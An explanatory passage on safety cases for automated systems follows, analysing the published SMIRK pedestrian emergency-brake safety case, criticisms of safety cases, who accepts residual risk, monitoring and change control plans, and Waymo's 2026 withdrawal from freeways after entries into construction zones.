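*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* is an early public attempt to carry out every stage. The Swedish team built its pedestrian emergency brake in a simulator and published the code, the data and a complete safety case with 34 pieces of documentation. The system brakes only if radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a detector recognises it as a pedestrian in the camera image, and a filter meant to prevent ghost braking accepts it as similar to the training data.

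The operating domain is a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The hazard of a missed pedestrian runs through the case like this:

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The car brakes automatically if, and only if, it is about to hit a pedestrian |
| Claim about the component | It identifies pedestrians in all valid scenarios when a collision is less than four seconds away |
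| Measurable requirement | It misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres |
| Test result | It missed 2,927 in 92,592 images, or 3.2% |

The step from "all valid scenarios" to "at most 7%" needs an argument. The obvious one is that another image follows a tenth of a second later, so one miss does little harm. The team therefore also required that, in 99% of five-image runs, the component miss a pedestrian no more than once. But the test allowed failures in 3% of runs instead of 1%. The component failed in 2.3% of runs, so it passed the test but did not meet the requirement as written.

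The other numerical requirements were an accuracy of 93% within 80 metres, false detections in at most 0.1% of images, a position error of no more than 50 centimetres and a speed of at least ten images a second. The team took most of its figures from earlier work and checked that they were workable, but did not derive them from an acceptable number of injuries.

The results with and without the filter are a real example of one control weakening another.

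| | Detector alone | With the filter | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections within 80 metres | 0.21% of images | 0.015% | 0.1% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | 0.18% of images | 3.2% | 7% |
| Runs of five images with at least two misses | 0.13% | 2.3% | 1% as written, 3% as tested |

The detector could not meet the limit on false detections without the filter. The filter removed 307 false detections but added 2,762 misses, about nine for each false detection removed. Roughly half of the original false detections were harmless, because they were badly placed boxes around real children, for whom braking would have been right.

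Nearly all the extra misses, 2,546 of them, involved a road worker, the only man in the verification images. The development images contained two men and a woman in ordinary or business clothes, so the filter probably rejected him as unfamiliar. All the extra misses were within 50 metres. If each figure appeared about equally often within that range, the system missed the road worker in 8% to 9% of his images there, over the 7% limit. The team examined the results for children closely, as the most troublesome group, and concluded that the system met every requirement.

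Such misses are more dangerous because the filter is also designed to keep rejecting an object once it has rejected it, whatever later images contain. A single wrong rejection can therefore cancel the braking for a whole encounter.

In tests of the complete system, the car began braking immediately in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, but it still hit the pedestrian in two of them, where the pedestrian was only 15 and 20 metres from the car at the start. It never braked in 13 scenarios with spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, but these tests don't show how the system would treat a bin bag or a bush. Even if the shapes had been a random sample of real objects, 13 tests without braking would be compatible with ghost braking about one time in five.

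The tests had no other traffic, so they could not include a rear-end collision. One simulator produced both the training and the test images, and it gave every pedestrian the same radar signature. The requirements also exclude people who are sitting or lying on the road. The team disclosed these limits and warned that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

### Do safety cases make systems safer?

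Leveson, who also developed STPA, argued in 2011 that confirmation bias leads people who must show that a system is safe to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. The SMIRK team's silence about the road worker is at least compatible with this bias. Supporters of safety cases reply that a good case includes the objections. Someone other than the writer looks for ways each claim could be false, and the case records what they found and how the team answered.

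The best-known safety case failure involved a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had left about 40% of hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The company acting as independent adviser had not checked the work properly. Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, but in a shorter form that the people who run the system write and use themselves.

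Safety cases are also criticized for false precision. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument and showed that the methods can give implausible results. The objection does not apply to every number in a safety case. SMIRK's 3.2%, for example, is a measurement that anyone can repeat. But it cannot be converted into a 96.8% probability that the car is safe, because that probability also depends on whether the requirements were right and the simulator was realistic.

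Independent assessment is harder to arrange. Engineers who had not built the model verified SMIRK, which is better than self-assessment, but they belonged to the same project. Outsiders have less reason to be lenient, but they know less about the system and depend on what the developer gives them. It would help if the developer wrote the safety case and an assessor the developer could not dismiss chose some of the tests.

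There is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work. William Greenwell and colleagues examined three real safety arguments in 2006 and found faulty reasoning in them. There seems to be no controlled study of whether safety cases reduce accidents, and the industries that use them differ from others in too many ways for a simple comparison. The best argument for safety cases is that they expose reasoning to criticism. For example, anyone can find the problem with SMIRK's road worker in the published counts without running the system, whereas a certificate would have hidden it. This argument supports publishing safety cases, but companies often keep theirs confidential.

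### Who accepts the remaining risk

Even a good safety case leaves some residual risk that somebody has to accept. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* summarises the process in SOTIF, a standard for road-vehicle hazards that arise without a malfunction. The developer tests known dangerous scenarios, searches for unknown ones, and then either records the remaining risk as acceptable or changes the system. The summary does not specify who decides whether the risk is acceptable.

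The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, specifies who may accept each level of risk. A programme manager may accept low and medium risks, but serious and high ones go to successively more senior officials, so an engineer with a deadline cannot accept a grave risk alone. A representative of the users must also agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. For the vans, the people most at risk are children who do not use the system, so the operator would need to consult the school or the road authority.

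In English health care, the manufacturer and the hospital each need a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. If a risk isn't clearly the responsibility of either side, each may still assume that the other has dealt with it.

The person who accepts a risk should record the limit that applies, the improvements the team rejected and their cost, who bears the risk, and when the acceptance expires. An acceptance for the vans might expire after a year, or as soon as the route changes. Whoever accepts a risk must also consider the total risk, as Article 9 requires.

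People may be reluctant to sign a safety case. SMIRK's industrial partners did not want their names anywhere that might suggest liability, so the team largely removed the record of which partner had contributed what. That was reasonable for an open research project, but in a commercial product it would leave nobody responsible for acting on bad news.

### What reopens the case

A safety case describes a system and its surroundings at one time. Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring that can show when it is out of date. Online monitoring checks whether the component still meets its requirements, while offline monitoring checks whether those requirements are still the right ones. They mention a prostate cancer diagnosis tool whose use in practice revealed a new hazard, which was that the tool could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the affected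 tissue. The tool's recall would have looked perfect despite this hazard, and the discovery sent the team back to its original hazard analysis.

Gradual change, or drift, is easiest to notice in frequent events. The vans make about five needless stops a month. If nothing has changed, a month with 12 or more will occur only about once in 15 years, so such a month is a good reason to investigate. Collisions with children are too rare for this. If the risk doubled, there would be a collision every three years instead of every six, and the operator might not notice for decades, so it has to count something more common, such as late braking for pedestrians.

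A new group of users or bystanders can immediately invalidate the evidence. If the vans start delivering to a rehabilitation hospital, they will meet far more people in wheelchairs, and a recall figure measured on ordinary streets will no longer apply. The operator knows about this change in advance, so it should test the detector on wheelchair users before accepting the contract.

A supplier may update a model without warning. Suppose a benefits chatbot answers 490 of 500 test questions correctly, and the supplier then replaces the underlying language model. The new model also gets 490 right, but its ten errors are about appeal deadlines, while the old model's were about office opening hours. The risk to claimants is now much greater. The benefits office should require notice of updates, keep the old version available, and compare the two versions' errors for each hazard. If a language model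 grades the answers, the office should not change that model at the same time, or it won't know which change affected the results.

Repeating the whole approval for every update would be slow, and it might keep useful corrections from patients. In December 2022, the US Congress authorised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve certain changes to medical devices in advance. The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, from December 2024, divides such a predetermined change control plan into three parts:

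- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with pass marks
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together

Once the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application if it follows the protocol. A breast screening company might plan to set a separate cut-off for each new type of scanner. It could commit to testing each cut-off on at least 200 cancers and withholding any whose recall is more than five percentage points below that of two radiologists.

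The third part of the plan addresses interactions between controls. For example, a lower cut-off and a retrained model may each be harmless alone but produce too many callbacks together. But a plan covers only changes that the manufacturer can describe beforehand and that stay within the device's intended use, so it would not help if a supplier's model were unexpectedly replaced. The manufacturer also runs the tests itself, so the objection about independence applies here too.

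### Waymo's withdrawal from freeways

In November 2026, Waymo took its driverless cars off freeways across the United States. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Another had apparently tried to get around highway patrol officers holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles concluded that the repeated entries into work zones posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred the cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November.

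Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the order covers only California, but the company stopped freeway rides everywhere. Aguilar Prieto (2026) lists five areas with freeway service in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. In safety case terms, Waymo narrowed its operating domain because it could no longer support its claim about freeways.

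The same hazard had already led to a recall in June. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) counts at least 13 earlier entries into highway construction zones. In some, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, the cars drove past ramp closure signs. Miller's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (2026) reports that the company paused its freeway service and updated the software. The November entries mean that the evidence for this fix was inadequate. Either the update did not work, or it worked only for closures like the earlier ones. The second possibility would call for a wider search for untested kinds of closure.

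Waymo's overall record is good. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports the company's estimate that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the same estimate as an 82% reduction. Together, the figures imply about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

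None of these figures measures the risk at a construction closure. A car that enters a work zone and hits nobody does not add to the count of injury crashes. Even if all 13 entries before the June recall had injured somebody, the total would have risen only from about 185 to 198, and the reduction would have been 81% instead of 82%. To measure this hazard, Waymo would have to report how many closures its cars encountered. Thirteen entries would be alarming if the cars had encountered 130 closures, but might compare well with human drivers if they had encountered 13,000. The harm could also be worse than in an average crash, because a car at freeway speed may hit several workers on foot.

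A defender of the cars could object that the ban itself leads to deaths. If Waymo's average advantage also held on freeways, every million miles that passengers travelled with human drivers instead would add about three injury crashes. This objection is serious, but it is uncertain whether the advantage holds on freeways, and road workers bear the risk without being passengers. The safety case should also record that cars kept off freeways take city streets, where they meet more pedestrians.

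California will keep the restriction until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need them to encounter about 3,000 independent closures without entering any. Those closures would need to vary as much in signs, cones and police instructions as closures on real roads do. The order also forbids testing on California's freeways, so this evidence would have to come from simulations, closed tracks or freeways in other states.
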